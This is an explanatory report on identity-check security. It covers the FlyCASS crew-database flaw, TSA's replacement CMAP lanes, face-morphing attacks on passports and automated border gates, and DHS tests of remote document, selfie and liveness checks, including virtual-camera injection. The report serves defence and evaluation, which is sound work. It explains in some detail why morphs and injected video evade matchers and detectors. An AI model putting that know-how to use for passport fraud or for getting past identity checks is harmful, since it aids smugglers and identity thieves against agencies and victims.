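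The researchers' conduct was fairly consistent with good faith. They gave the test record a name that no officer could mistake for a real pilot's, reported the flaw promptly, and waited almost four months after FlyCASS was cut off before publishing. Creating the record was their most debatable step. They could have stopped once they had administrator rights, which already proved a serious flaw. But then they would not have known that adding an employee required no second approval, and TSA, which disputed the danger even after a successful test, could more easily have dismissed it as theoretical. However, they altered a system that controlled access to cockpits, and a mistake could have affected real crews.

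The law also helps explain why the dispute remains unresolved. To prove TSA wrong, one of the researchers would have had to present a false airline ID to an officer, and no reasonable researcher would take that risk just to do that. TSA listed false documents among the grounds for civil penalties and disqualification from KCM, and treated criminal enforcement as a separate matter.

The lack of an invitation also meant that nobody had agreed in advance who would receive the report, who would reply, or when the researchers could publish. Even the official catalogue entry relies on the researchers' word that FlyCASS had closed the gap.

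### The lane that replaced Known Crewmember

TSA has since begun replacing KCM with a programme it runs itself, the Crewmember Access Point (CMAP). It had planned the change for the end of 2025, but the first lanes opened in the week of 22 June 2026 at Washington's two main airports, and Las Vegas followed soon after. In an undated episode, the presenters of Engage, a podcast for Delta Air Lines pilots, told listeners to expect the early removal of KCM equipment the following week.

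Under CMAP, the airline sends TSA a list of its crew and marks those who have consented to take part, according to AirlineGeeks' *TSA Sets Fee for New Crew Screening Program*. Everyone listed undergoes checks of criminal history, immigration status and links to terrorism. At the lane, TSA photographs the crew member and compares the picture with an image in federal databases. Biometric Update's *TSA expands biometric identity checks to airline crews* identifies the comparison software as CBP's Traveler Verification Service. Crew members who fail the match or are randomly selected must go to a passenger checkpoint.

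The important change is that the reference photo now comes from government records, not from the airline. Somebody who broke into a small airline's account could therefore no longer swap an enrolled pilot's photo for their own. *CMAP Expands to DFW and ORD on July 12th* (2026), a notice from APFA, the flight attendants' union at American Airlines, describes a requirement that reflects this reliance on government records. Crew members with a foreign passport must have entered the United States on it at least once before CMAP will work for them.

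An intruder could still try to add a name to the crew lists. If they enrolled a real person with a clean history and a passport, the background checks might find nothing wrong and the face would match. TSA still relies on the airline to tell it whether that person works as a pilot. The new arrangement therefore verifies identity better than employment, and its security depends on how carefully TSA checks changes to the lists. It also concentrates more of the risk in federal systems, including those of an agency that auditors criticised in September 2026 for neglecting its privileged accounts.

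The FlyCASS flaw may have had little to do with the reform. In its published notice to AirlineGeeks, TSA did not mention the flaw but listed better cybersecurity and identity checks as benefits of moving the programme into government. One Mile at Time's *TSA’s Crewmember Access Point (CMAP) Replaces Known Crewmember (KCM)* (2026) quotes as reasons the end of the KCM contract, operational risk and TSA's legal responsibility for access to secure areas. It also recalls earlier talk of crew smuggling drugs and cash. The idea of adding a biometric is much older than the flaw. Security Magazine's *Airline Crew Identity to be Verified Through Biometrics* (2009) described TSA standards for a crew lane that would have combined a biometric with the photo and employment record in CASS. CMAP does not cover the cockpit jumpseat, where a gate agent still has to check an airline's records to see whether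 a stranger is one of its pilots.

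## Morphed passport photos at automated border gates

A website flaw allowed Carroll and Curry to attach any photo to a crew record. Two people who want to share a passport can get a similar result without breaking into anything. One applies with a morph of their two faces, and if the passport office accepts the picture, both may be able to pass an automated gate as the rightful holder. In the best-documented real cases, the buyers were migrants, whereas the textbook example pairs a wanted criminal with an applicant who has a clean record.

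### Why one photo can match two people

A gate has to recognise travellers from portraits that may be ten years old or taken in a studio with very different light. Its operator therefore sets the match threshold low enough to allow for considerable differences between the portrait on the chip and the live face. A morphed portrait of two people can resemble each of them closely enough to meet that threshold.

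Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann tested Dlib, an open-source matcher, in *Humans Vs. Algorithms*. Dlib turns a face into 128 numbers, the coordinates of a point, and by default counts two pictures as the same person if their points are less than 0.6 apart. Suppose two strangers' points are 1.0 apart, so neither could use the other's photo. If a morph, a blend of their two faces, has a point midway between theirs, it is 0.5 from each and matches both people. For two lookalikes whose points are 0.8 apart, a midway morph is only 0.4 from each, which leaves more room for ageing or bad light. Real software may not place a morph exactly midway, so some morphs fail to match one person or both.

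A more accurate face matcher is usually easier to fool with a morphed photo. In *Morphing Attack Detection* (2023), the biometrics researcher Christoph Busch calls this the "morphing attack paradox". If two products each accept one stranger in 10,000, the more accurate one rejects fewer honest travellers because it tolerates larger changes in a person's appearance, and that tolerance also lets more morphs through.

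At a 2026 workshop, Mei Ngan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) showed results for five leading developers, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. Over seven years, their software had come to miss far fewer genuine matches, but its vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all. Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna was slightly more hopeful at the same workshop. Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope* reported her early finding that matchers are becoming more resistant, although morphs are improving too. The two results need not conflict, because they use different measures. NIST counts the share of morphs that match both people, while Franco's measure, from the standard ISO/IEC 20059:2025, also accounts for how many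 matchers a morph fools and with how many live pictures.

The morph must also get past the official who handles the application. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, explain that the two faces need not contribute equally, so a picture can look almost exactly like the applicant and still contain enough of the second person to fool commercial matchers. In many countries the applicant submits a small printed photo, which the office scans. Printing and scanning hide many of the flaws that blending leaves.

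A passport issued with a morphed photo needs no later alteration, so it passes every optical and electronic check at the gate. The attacker also doesn't need to know which matcher the gate uses, unlike someone who optimises changes to a photo against a particular model. American checkpoints can be vulnerable too, because TSA and CBP fill their galleries partly with passport and visa photographs, which could include a morph submitted with an application.

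### From the "magic passport" to tests of border guards

Busch told a conference held by Frontex, the EU's border agency, that specialists had known about the risk since 2009. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) was the first paper to demonstrate it, using the story of a wanted man who asks a friend to help him travel. According to *Face Morphing*, a page by the same University of Bologna research group, the work showed that automatic face recognition is "very sensitive" to a realistic picture with the features of two people.

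That did not show how well people would do, and the attack has to fool an official at the passport office and perhaps another at the border. In a follow-up published in 2016, which Makrushin and colleagues summarise, the Bologna group made 80 morphs and asked 44 border guards and 543 laypeople to match them against the original faces. The guards accepted 74.9% of the morphs and the laypeople 57.6%. The guards also accepted slightly more of the genuine pairs, 91.7% against the laypeople's 87.8%.

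The gap between those two acceptance rates, a rough measure of how well each group told morphs from genuine photos, was 17 percentage points for the guards and 30 for the laypeople. The guards were therefore more willing to accept any pair of pictures, perhaps because nearly everyone they meet at work is honest. Three commercial matchers did no better, accepting a very high share of the same morphs.

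Makrushin and colleagues think these results overstate the danger at a border, because the photos used for blending and for matching had much the same pose and lighting. In 2018 they ran a more realistic test online. Participants first learned what morphs look like. They then judged 15 passport photos in isolation, 10 of them morphs, and compared another 15, nine of them morphs, with short videos of travellers approaching a desk. The researchers kept only the answers of the 282 participants who did not know anyone pictured.

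When participants saw only the photo, they caught 84.6% of the morphs and wrongly flagged about 17% of the genuine pictures. They did worse when they compared the photo with a video, which is closer to a border guard's job. In that task, the 49 participants who already knew about morphing rejected 67.6% of the morphs and the beginners rejected 64.9%, so prior knowledge made little difference. The researchers also tested two face matchers on the comparison task, using the thresholds their makers recommend.

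| Who compared the faces | Morphs wrongly accepted | Genuine travellers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 34.7% | 22.7% |
| Commercial matcher | 0 of 9 | 3 of 6 |
| Dlib | 6 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

With a better threshold, the commercial matcher would have sorted all 15 travellers correctly. But the researchers found that threshold using the correct results for those same travellers, and an airport has to choose one before travellers arrive.

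Software built to detect morphs did better still. One detector, a neural network, made no mistakes on the 15 photos that the human participants had judged on their own. But the sample is very small. By the calculation for tests without failures, a detector that catches all 10 morphs could still miss up to 26% of morphs in general, and one that clears all five genuine photos could still raise false alarms on up to 45% of genuine photos. Makrushin and colleagues warn against generalising from the algorithms' error rates. They deliberately used automatic morphs with visible flaws, so a careful forger's work would probably have fooled more people.

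Other tests have confirmed that professionals find the task hard. The University of Reading's *Man vs Machine* reports that, even with a trusted live photo to compare with the suspect one, border guards averaged 64.7% accuracy and face comparison experts 72.6%, against the 50% expected from guessing.

Evidence on whether warnings help is mixed. In a 2017 experiment with low-quality morphs, people accepted 68% of them at first, but only 21% once they could call a photo a morph. At the 2026 workshop, the psychologist David Robertson described a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of evenly blended morphs, and explaining the attack to them improved that by only 10%. He suggested giving the job to "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural talent for matching unfamiliar faces.

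### Cases at real borders

In one of the first known cases, a German activist protested in 2018 by obtaining a genuine passport with a photo that blended the activist's face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, as Ferrara recounted in Frontex's *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020). The passport office evidently did not recognise Mogherini in the photo, although she was often in the news.

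Smugglers soon began selling the method. According to Busch, Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. The buyers were Albanians. Each got a Slovenian passport whose photo combined the buyer's face with the Slovenian holder's, and an itinerary to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw.

Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry gave more detail in a talk covered by Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022). The cases seem to have begun in 2020 with several passengers on one flight. They got through automated gates, but a Polish border guard caught one of them. The travellers were seeking refugee status in Canada and had paid between €15,000 and €30,000. These crossings are better evidence than any laboratory result that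 morphs work at real gates, although they do not show how often morphs succeed.

Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* reports a much larger number, saying Europe's border inspectors have found more than 1,000 cases. Busch gave the same figure in his 2023 talk and was the expert Science Norway interviewed, so the two reports are probably not independent. Neither breaks the figure down by country or year, or explains what counts as a case.

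By contrast, agencies surveyed by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on manipulated identity photos, reported finding few morphs. The 20 agencies, from 19 countries, included passport offices, border posts and police forces. About half had never discovered a morph, and the others had found between one and five each, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. Some of the agencies had recorded over a hundred cases of other kinds of photo manipulation.

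If about 10 agencies found at most five morphs each, the survey covers no more than about 50 cases. Ljubljana's airport police alone found nearly that many in one year. Either the survey missed the places with the most cases or the agencies counted differently. Whichever is true, most of the claimed 1,000 must come from elsewhere.

These figures don't show how common morphs are. The number of detected cases equals the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of detection, which nobody knows. Forty cases could mean 50 attempts of which police caught 80%, or 4,000 of which they caught 1%. When a morph works, the border records an ordinary crossing by the passport's holder. Ngan and Grother (2025) call the prevalence unknown in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, NIST's guidance on the subject, and add that the known cases came to light through traditional border and immigration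 work. People also found most of the morphs in the iMARS survey without software, so an agency that reported none may have had none or may not have looked closely.

Known cases are a biased sample. Once police discover one smuggling ring, they look harder at similar passports on the same route, so the number of known cases rises there while other routes go unexamined.

Some suspected cases may not be morphs. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* describes applications to Australia's visa app in which different travellers' features appeared in the middle of the same person's head, above the same yellow shirt. The pictures looked AI-generated, but officials couldn't be certain without the original photos.

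### Detecting a blended photo

A passport office that receives a new application may have only the submitted photo to check. Single-image detectors search it for traces of blending, such as double edges around the iris or lost fine detail. Some examine noise, the faint random variation in a digital picture. Each camera leaves its own noise pattern, so a photo blended from two cameras' pictures contains a mixture of both patterns.

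Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* that early morph detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs when the threshold allowed a false alarm on one unmorphed photo in 100. The exception was a detector from Bologna, which missed 5% of the morphs that NIST had made with Bologna's own published technique. After NIST printed and scanned a sample of photos, most detectors labelled nearly all of them as morphs, including the unmorphed ones.

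The best single-image detectors have improved greatly since then, but they still depend on being trained on similar morphs. In August 2025, NIST reported that they could detect up to 100% of morphs, again with false alarms on 1% of honest photos, if they had been trained on morphs from the same software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40%. An attacker who switches to a new program may therefore evade a detector that performed very well in tests. Kiran Raja of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology says the hardest morphs to detect are those made with diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. To reduce the dependence on known software, a team at the University of Ljubljana trained a detector on imitations of the traces that morphing leaves, without making any morphs. The team found that it handled unfamiliar morphs better.

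At a gate, the software also has the live picture. Differential detectors compare it with the passport photo, looking for signs that the photo contains somebody besides the traveller. They mostly build on face recognition and rely less on the flaws of a particular morphing program, so their results are more consistent. NIST found in 2025 that the best caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, depending on how they were made. A related technique, demorphing, uses the live face to work out what the other person in the blend looks like, which could also help police find the accomplice.

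Ageing is the main difficulty for detectors that compare two pictures. Ferrara told the Frontex conference that ten years of ageing and changes in hair or make-up can alter a face more than morphing does. A detector then has to distinguish a passport photo that includes somebody else's face from one that shows the holder when younger. Gates that film the traveller may have a small advantage, since software can discard the poorest frames and use the best.

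### How many alarms would be false

The 2026 workshop gave a useful figure for a leading comparison-based detector. As Biometric Update reported, Ngan said it would catch roughly 72% of morphs while raising a false alarm on one honest traveller in 100. This sounds accurate, but its value depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose 100,000 travellers use an airport's gates in a day and 10 of them carry morphed passports:

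- 10 × 0.72 ≈ 7 morphs caught, with 3 missed.
- 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 honest travellers flagged.

Only about one alarm in 140 would be correct. If officers spent five minutes on each alarm, they would need 84 hours of work a day to find seven morphs. At a false non-match rate of 1%, the matcher would also wrongly reject 1,000 travellers, though some of them might also trigger a morph alarm.

A stricter threshold would cut false alarms, but the same detector would then miss more morphs. NIST's continuing evaluation, *FATE MORPH*, now summarises detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would mean flagging about 300 honest travellers in this example. The iMARS project set its single-image detectors a looser target of false alarms on fewer than 8% of honest photos. They met it while missing no more than 10% of morphs, according to Biometric Update. At a passport office with 10,000 applications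 a day, a rate just under 8% would still flag almost 800 honest applicants daily.

Alarms are more useful where morphs are more common. If smugglers favour one route and 10 of its 1,000 passengers carry morphs, the detector with the 72% catch rate would catch seven and flag only about 10 honest people, so an officer could take every alarm seriously. In a conference discussion covered by Biometric Update, a speaker similarly argued that a detector whose error rate seems too high may still help guards who combine it with other signs of risk.

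Ngan suggested running detectors "behind the scenes" at first and investigating the flagged photos afterwards. This would spare travellers the delay, but anyone with a morphed passport would already have crossed the border. An airport also could not estimate how common morphs are from the number of alarms alone. The detector would flag 1.000% of the 100,000 travellers if none had a morphed photo and 1.007% if 10 did. The airport could not tell these cases apart unless it knew its false-alarm rate to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, so it would have to investigate each alarm.

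Ngan and Grother recommend a second inspection for travellers whom a detector flags at the border. They advise officers to look for scars, moles or ear shapes that differ between the passport photo and the person, and to take a new, high-quality photo. If the passport is only a year or two old and its photo matches even the new one much less well than photos of the same person normally match, a morph becomes a plausible explanation. With a nine-year-old passport, ageing could just as well be the cause. Some passports also store fingerprints, which passport offices usually collect in person, so checking them would expose an accomplice who shares only the photo.

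### Controlling the photo

Detecting morphs at the border would be largely unnecessary if passport offices never accepted them. NIST's guidance therefore describes controlling the photograph as one of the most effective defences. The safest arrangement is live enrolment, in which an official watches the applicant sit for the photo, so the applicant has no file or print to alter. Norway, Sweden and Hungary had adopted it by 2023, according to Busch, while Finland was moving to a system in which photo studios digitally sign their pictures and send them to the passport office.

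Germany has combined the two approaches. Applicants must have the photo taken at a passport office or use a photographer who submits it digitally, as Biometric Update's *Germany bans passport photo morphing to prevent biometric spoofs at border checks* reported. Applicants can no longer bring their own print, which was the easiest way to submit a morphed photo, but the system still depends on the photographer's honesty. Even if a secure connection identifies the studio, someone there could blend the photo with another face before sending it. NIST accepts certified photographers as a way to save applicants a long journey, provided that the authorities train and vet them and the photos go straight to the issuing agency.

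If an unattended photo booth sends its pictures directly to the government, the applicant cannot replace the file but could hold up a tablet showing a morph to the camera. NIST therefore advises that these booths also have presentation attack detection.

Where applicants still supply their own photos, a passport office can search each new photo against its database of earlier applicants, as NIST suggests. Many offices can already do this. For an honest renewal, the search should return the applicant's old photos with very high scores. For a morph, it should return photos of one or both contributors with scores that are high but noticeably reduced. In cases like the Slovenian ones, the foreign buyer would probably not be in the national database, so the only clue would be the applicant's reduced score, and for a first passport there might be no clue at all.

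Even if one country eliminated morphed photos from its own passports, its gates would remain vulnerable because they also accept foreign passports. The EU has not made live enrolment compulsory. A 2019 regulation on identity cards says only that member states "could consider" it, and Ferrara and Franco think universal adoption is very unlikely. NIST suggests that gates might skip morph detection for passports from countries that use live enrolment, to reduce false alarms. This exemption would have to depend on the date of issue as well as the country, since smugglers could otherwise use passports issued before the change.

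Busch expects those older passports to remain a problem for at least ten years. If a country issues ten-year passports at a steady rate, 70% of those in circulation will still carry photos from the old system three years after a switch to live enrolment, and 50% will after five years. The last morphs to expire will be among the hardest to detect, because their holders will have aged by almost a decade since the photo was taken.

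## Fake documents, masks and synthetic video in the US government's identity rally

An applicant who brings a morphed print to a passport office at least has to meet an official, but someone proving their identity on a phone may deal only with software that receives a photo of an identity document and a selfie. The Science and Technology Directorate (S&T), the research arm of DHS, tested commercial products of this kind in 2025. Its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) was a year-long series of tests at the Maryland Test Facility, where researchers from the contractor SAIC work with S&T.

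*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check into three parts. Document validation decides whether the identity document is genuine, face recognition compares the selfie with the portrait on the document, and presentation attack detection (PAD) decides whether the selfie shows a live person. The rally had a separate track for each part, so a vendor could enter a face matcher without a document checker.

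### How the rally worked

RIVR was a scenario test with real people, ordinary phones and prepared attacks. For the face-matching track, 1,632 volunteers used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. For each kind of error, S&T set a threshold for acceptable performance and a stricter goal for mature products. *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a page by Paravision, one of the vendors, lists both standards for face matching.

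| Error | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software cannot extract a face from the selfie | 5% | 1% |
| Software cannot extract a face from the document | 5% | 1% |
| Software rejects a genuine user | 5% | 1% |
| Software accepts an impostor | 0.05% | 0.01% |

S&T published the results under aliases such as "PAD-A2" and let vendors choose whether to identify themselves. This probably persuaded more companies to take part, but it limits what a buyer can learn. Most vendors that did well identified themselves, while those with the worst results could keep selling their products without being linked to the test. Entry was also voluntary, so products whose makers expected to do badly may be missing.

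The rally grew out of the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration of 2023 and 2024, which had the same three tracks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes a document track in which 12 systems judged 1,000 real state identity cards and 1,000 fakes. S&T never released the detailed results, but it recommended choosing systems with error rates below 10%. NIST put that figure into its federal guidance on digital identity. In the PAD track, which involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks, four of the 21 systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of the printouts and screens, but one system missed 88%.

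### Matching a selfie to a licence

Face matching was the strongest of the three tracks in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, 10 of the 16 systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals. Three of the others rejected more than half of the genuine users. Yevgeniy Sirotin of SAIC told a webinar that some products failed before comparing any faces because they could not crop the portrait from the image of the document. The selfies caused little difficulty.

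Random comparisons understate the threat from an impostor who chooses a suitable document, so S&T also compared volunteers of similar age, sex and race. For the median system, a false match was about 11 times as likely in these comparisons as in random ones.

Suppose a matcher accepts one random impostor in 10,000, exactly the rally's goal. An impostor of similar age, sex and race would then get through about 0.11% of the time, which still sounds safe. But a criminal with 1,000 stolen licences could try them all:

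- Random licences: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10% chance of at least one match.
- Licences from similar people: 1 − (1 − 0.0011)^1,000 ≈ 67%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices them, but it helps explain why a leak of document images, like the one that TSA's lack of control over its vendor made possible, could be useful to an impostor. Someone who chose the licences with photos most like their own face would need fewer attempts.

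Paravision was the only vendor to keep false matches below 0.01% for similar people while also meeting every other goal. Two other systems met the goal for similar people but missed another. In the ordinary comparisons, Paravision had 26 false matches in nearly 8 million, while the other systems that met the standard goals had between 60 and 146. Shufti, which also met the standard goals, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons between similar people and called this strong resistance to impostors. That rate, 0.02%, is twice the goal for random impostors. A system can achieve a low false match rate by rejecting almost everyone, so the rate means little without knowing how often the system rejects genuine users.

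Some of the figures come from small samples. Paravision's worst result for extracting a face from a document was one failure in 298 attempts, with Maryland licences photographed on the Pixel 7. That is about 0.3%, but the true failure rate for that licence and phone could be as high as 1.9%, nearly double the goal.

### Telling real licences from fakes

The document results were much worse. S&T tested seven systems with fakes obtained through a laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the department's criminal investigation agency. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system met the thresholds for every kind of error.

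Three of the systems show how differently the products behaved. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* names the vendors of two.

| System | Genuine documents rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DVS 6 (Microblink) | 3.15% | 0.88% |
| DVS 5 (Incode) | 0.6% | 13.79% |
| DVS 4 (undisclosed) | Over 97% | Over 10% |

Incode met two of the three goals, rejecting few genuine documents and rarely suffering a system error, and publicly claimed success. Its software also accepted about one in seven fake documents. That rate might be acceptable to a company that loses money whenever a customer gives up, particularly if it has other ways to catch fraud, but an agency that relied on the document check to keep out impostors would consider it a serious failure.

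DVS 4 was worse than no check at all because it accepted fewer than 3% of genuine documents but more than 10% of fakes. Its approval was therefore evidence that a document was fake. If one document in 100 were fake, about one in 30 of those it accepted would be fake.

The sources disagree about how broad the test was. Biometric Update says the documents S&T used came from Maryland and California. In *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, Microblink's chief executive, Hartley Thompson, describes more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington, DC, along with thousands of fakes. The difference matters because the earlier demonstration found that performance depended on the issuing state and the phone used to photograph the card, so a system that does well on two states' licences could be poor at recognising the rest.

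Fakes are hard to detect partly because a phone picture captures only some of the evidence. Genuine cards have features that change when tilted or appear only under ultraviolet light. Thompson reports that the organisers confirmed their material with multispectral tools, which examine a document under several kinds of light. The software had to match those findings using only an ordinary photograph. Microblink's result shows that this is possible with the rally's fakes, although a forger who knew which features a phone can capture might concentrate on those.

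### Masks, screens and live faces

Facephi, a vendor that took part in the earlier demonstration, lists the three classes of attack used there, and vendors' 2025 results refer to the same letters:

- Class A covers printed photos and pictures on a screen.
- Class B covers paper masks and video played on a screen.
- Class C covers sophisticated attacks that need specialised hardware and substantial investment.

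An active PAD system asks the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while a passive one examines a picture or video that the phone has already captured. Passive checks are faster and easier to use but had a reputation for being weaker.

In 2025, that reputation was mostly deserved. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the threshold for APCER, the share of attacks that PAD classes as genuine. According to Paravision, the next-best passive system had an error rate eight times as high, which would be about 14%. Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold or the stricter goal, but only two of the six kept BPCER, the share of genuine users classed as attacks, within the 5% threshold.

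| System | Type | Attacks accepted | Genuine users rejected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-P9 (Paravision) | Passive | 1.7% | About 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| PAD-A5 (Idemia) | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| PAD-A2 (Identy.io) | Active | 0% | 6% | 18.1 seconds |

Identy.io's system stopped every attack in all three classes but missed the BPCER threshold by one percentage point. Whether it is better than Paravision's depends on how common attacks are. Suppose 100,000 honest people and 100 attackers use each system. Identy.io's would wrongly reject 6,000 honest people and admit no attackers, while Paravision's would wrongly reject about 500 and admit two attackers. A bank might be unwilling to turn away about 5,500 more honest people to stop two attackers, but an agency issuing travel credentials might accept this if staff could quickly help those rejected.

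Identy.io's zero also has a margin of error. If its system faced, say, 200 attacks, the true rate could still be 1.5%, close to Paravision's 1.7%. The uncertainty about masks alone would be larger, because they would be only some of those attacks.

The classes are a rough guide to an attacker's cost, but a system that stops the expensive attacks may still miss cheaper ones. Aware entered one active and one passive system, and said that the passive one blocked every class C attack, according to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*. Since Paravision's was the only passive system to meet the APCER threshold, Aware's must have let through too many attacks from the cheaper classes. Aware's active system blocked every attack in classes A and B. A buyer who looked only at results for the most advanced masks would have overestimated the passive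 system.

The 2025 thresholds were also looser than those in the earlier demonstration. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that S&T's earlier benchmark was below 3% for both errors. Idemia's system met all the 2025 thresholds, but its error rates would have missed both earlier benchmarks.

### Bad light and unsupervised selfies

How often a PAD system rejects genuine users depends heavily on how they take the picture. Howard and colleagues tested this separately in September 2024 with 634 paid volunteers, the same three phone models and nine passive systems from different vendors. Each vendor had configured its system to reject about 1% of genuine users.

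Seven of the nine systems rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone under office lighting, with a staff member guiding the volunteer and checking the picture. Four did so when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic capture app, and only one did in near-darkness (20 lux or less). The researchers' statistical model predicts that a typical system that rejects 1.4% of genuine users in the office would reject 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

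The choice of phone mattered almost as much as the choice of vendor. In low light, one system rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone but 4% on the Galaxy. RIVR used the same three phone models, while the public uses thousands, so an average across the three may hide a phone on which a product hardly works.

Howard and colleagues did not measure attacks in this experiment, but they point out an indirect danger. Because almost all users are honest, an operator who receives complaints from people in dim rooms will want to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold also lets more attacks through in good light, and attackers can choose the lighting they use.

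### Combining the checks

A fraudster who uses a fake document and also hides behind somebody else's face has to beat two of the checks. Suppose 10% of fake documents pass document validation and 3% of face attacks pass PAD. If the errors are independent, the chance of passing both is

0.10 × 0.03 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

This looks like strong protection from two mediocre checks, but the result depends on the independence assumption, which may well be false. A poor camera or bad light could make both checks less reliable at once. Suppose one session in 10 takes place in such conditions, where 55% of fake documents and 21% of face attacks succeed. In the other nine, the rates are 5% and 1%. The averages are still 10% and 3%, but the chance of passing both is now

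0.1 × 0.55 × 0.21 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.012, or 1.2%.

That is four times as high. An attacker who always arranged the bad conditions would succeed more than 11% of the time.

The 0.3% figure also applies to a single attempt. If the service allowed 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 26%. Attempts that reuse the same fake are not independent, because a fake that failed once will probably fail again and one that worked may keep working for other accounts. The attacker also benefits if the service reveals which check failed and lets the user repeat only that step. The attacker would then need an average of about 10 attempts to pass the document check and 33 to pass PAD, or 43 in all. If each failure meant starting over without an explanation, the average would be 333.

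Many attackers need to beat only one of the two checks, so multiplying the two rates understates their chance of success. A forger who puts their own portrait on a fake licence presents a real, live face that matches the document, so the relevant rate is the document check's 10%. A thief with a genuine licence has to beat only the face check. The whole system is therefore about as secure as its weaker check, which in the 2025 results was usually the document check.

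For honest users, the errors compound because each person has to pass every check. A system that only just met the thresholds would accept 90% of genuine documents, 95% of live faces and 95% of true matches, so about 81% of honest users would pass all three checks. Including the two kinds of extraction failure would lower that to 73%.

The earlier demonstration produced even lower figures. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) reports that S&T evaluated 3,024 combinations of PAD, face recognition and document validation, and that the median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users. Three checks that each accept 77% of genuine users would together give that result. Biometric Update's *Remote selfie verification challenges raise questions about US fraud reduction plans* reports that about 5% of the combinations verified at least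 90% of genuine users. Fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use.

A median over every possible combination does not predict how any real product would perform, since a supplier would not knowingly pair its matcher with the worst document checker available. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) covers five finished products, which participants tried in random order on their own phones. SAIC gives the median acceptance rate in that study as 85%. This is much better than 46%, but at that rate 15 in every 100 honest people would still need another way to prove who they are. SAIC sells testing services and has an interest in showing that products need them, though the figures come from government-sponsored studies.

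### Video that never passed through the lens

An injection attack bypasses the real camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes attacks in which a virtual camera, a program that the device treats as a camera, supplies images to the anti-spoofing software. These images may come from a prepared picture or video of the victim. In a more elaborate version, a real camera films the impostor, and a deepfake program swaps in the victim's face before the images reach the software.

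Injected images may contain none of the traces of paper, screens or masks that PAD is designed to detect. An old recording of the real victim contains nothing synthetic, so even a perfect deepfake detector would not flag it. The check would have to establish that the video was both genuine and new.

Encryption does not solve the problem. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) explains that the false images enter at capture, before a secure connection carries them to the server. The connection then protects the attacker's video from tampering just as it would protect an honest user's. The paper also notes that injection is especially easy on a personal computer, where virtual cameras have many ordinary uses, but generally takes more specialised hardware or software on a phone.

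Defenders can check several things:

- **The source:** Software can look for signs that the images come from a virtual camera, the approach tested in *Virtual camera detection*.
- **The device:** The app can check whether somebody has modified it or the phone's operating system.
- **The timing:** The service can ask for an unpredictable movement or flash a random sequence of colours on the user's face, which an old recording will not contain.
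- **The picture:** A detector can search for traces of generated or swapped faces.

None of these defences is sufficient alone. The attacker owns the device and may be able to falsify what it reports about itself. A real-time face swap can follow instructions to turn or blink, and a detector trained on last year's generators may miss fakes made with this year's, as happened with morphs. Combining the defences helps, but the assumption that they fail independently is again doubtful, because someone who controls the phone can interfere with several of them at once.

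### Testing for injection

A European technical specification for injection attack detection (IAD), CEN/TS 18099, partly makes up for the lack of injection tests in the international PAD standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3. Liang (2026), in *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*, lists both among the tests that one vendor had passed. Persona (2026), another identity company, calls CEN/TS 18099 the first standard of its kind and announced in November that it had been certified at the top level.

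Burt (2026) counted only eight vendors that had passed an independent test as of September 2026 (*Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*). Idemia's identity business joined them in October, after its software blocked all the attacks in an assessment by the testing laboratory BixeLab (Burt, 2026, *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*).

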